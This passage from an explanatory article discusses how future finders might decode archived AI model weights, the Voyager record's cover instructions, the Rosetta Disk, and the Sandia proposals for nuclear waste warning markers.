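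But to use the weights, a finder would also need to know which calculations to do with them and in what order, and would need the table that links the model's numbers to pieces of text. Programmers can write the calculations in a few hundred lines of code, but working out both the code and the table from the weights would be extremely difficult. The finder would also need a computer, because each piece of text takes about 140 billion arithmetic operations. Someone doing one operation a second by hand would need more than 4,000 years to produce a single word or part of a word.

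Damage could also be a problem. Models usually tolerate small errors, but in 2024 researchers found that removing a single carefully chosen number from a model could leave it unable to write sensible text.

If the instructions survived too, a model that could process pictures might help with the last step in the chain. A finder could give it a picture of a river, get the word "river" back, and gradually build a dictionary. Ordinary files can't respond like that. But the model would also give some false answers, and nobody would be left to correct them. So archive builders would be wise to include plain text and pictures alongside the weights, with the instructions engraved large enough to see.

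### Messages for strangers

The designers of the Voyager record tried to avoid language altogether. Drawings on the cover show how to place the needle, which NASA supplied with the record. The cover gives the playing speed without using seconds. It shows a hydrogen atom changing between two states, which produces radio waves with a period of about 0.7 billionths of a second anywhere in the universe. The time for one turn of the record, 3.6 seconds, is written in binary as a number of these periods, about 5.1 billion. The cover also shows the start of a picture signal and the circle that should appear as the first picture, so a finder can check the result.

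In 2017 an engineer named Ron Barry recovered the pictures from the sound on the Voyager record, but he already knew what they showed. The art historian Ernst Gombrich had objected in 1972 that an earlier plaque on the Pioneer probes depended on human habits of drawing. Its arrow, he argued, would mean nothing to anyone who had never used arrows. The Voyager cover depends on such habits too, since it shows the record from above and from the side, and the finder must recognize both drawings as the same object. Its map of the Sun's position uses 14 pulsars, which are stars that flash regularly, but their flashing slows over time and they can be seen only from certain directions.

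The Rosetta Disk makes it easier to notice that there is something to read. On the front, text in eight languages starts large enough to read with the naked eye and shrinks as it spirals inwards, which suggests that the finder should look closer. Many of the disk's languages include the opening chapters of Genesis, because missionaries had already translated them so widely. Using the same text makes the languages easy to compare, but Genesis is an odd sample of how people talk. Parallel texts also help most if the reader already knows one of the languages. Jean-François Champollion deciphered the original Rosetta Stone with help from its Greek text and his knowledge of Coptic, a descendant of ancient Egyptian. Somebody who knew no human language would have 1,500 languages to compare with each other, but no familiar one to start from.

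Experts on nuclear waste have also considered how to leave messages that people will understand far in the future, but theirs are meant to keep people away. In 1993 Sandia National Laboratories published the ideas of two teams, 13 experts in all, for marking a waste site in New Mexico for 10,000 years. The experts included Drake and Jon Lomberg, who had helped design the Voyager record. The proposals included a field of giant stone thorns and messages ranging from a simple sign that people had built something there to detailed technical records. The written warnings would be in the six official languages of the United Nations and in Navajo.

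A spectacular monument might attract the people it was meant to keep out, as the pyramids attracted robbers. Symbols can also change meaning. Carl Sagan, who led the work on the Voyager record, recommended a skull and crossbones, but that sign can suggest pirates as well as poison. In some medieval Christian art, the skull at the foot of the cross belongs to Adam and stands for the hope of resurrection. The teams also suggested pictures of human faces showing horror or pain. These could work for people who knew no modern language, but a reader of another species would first have to learn what a human face was.
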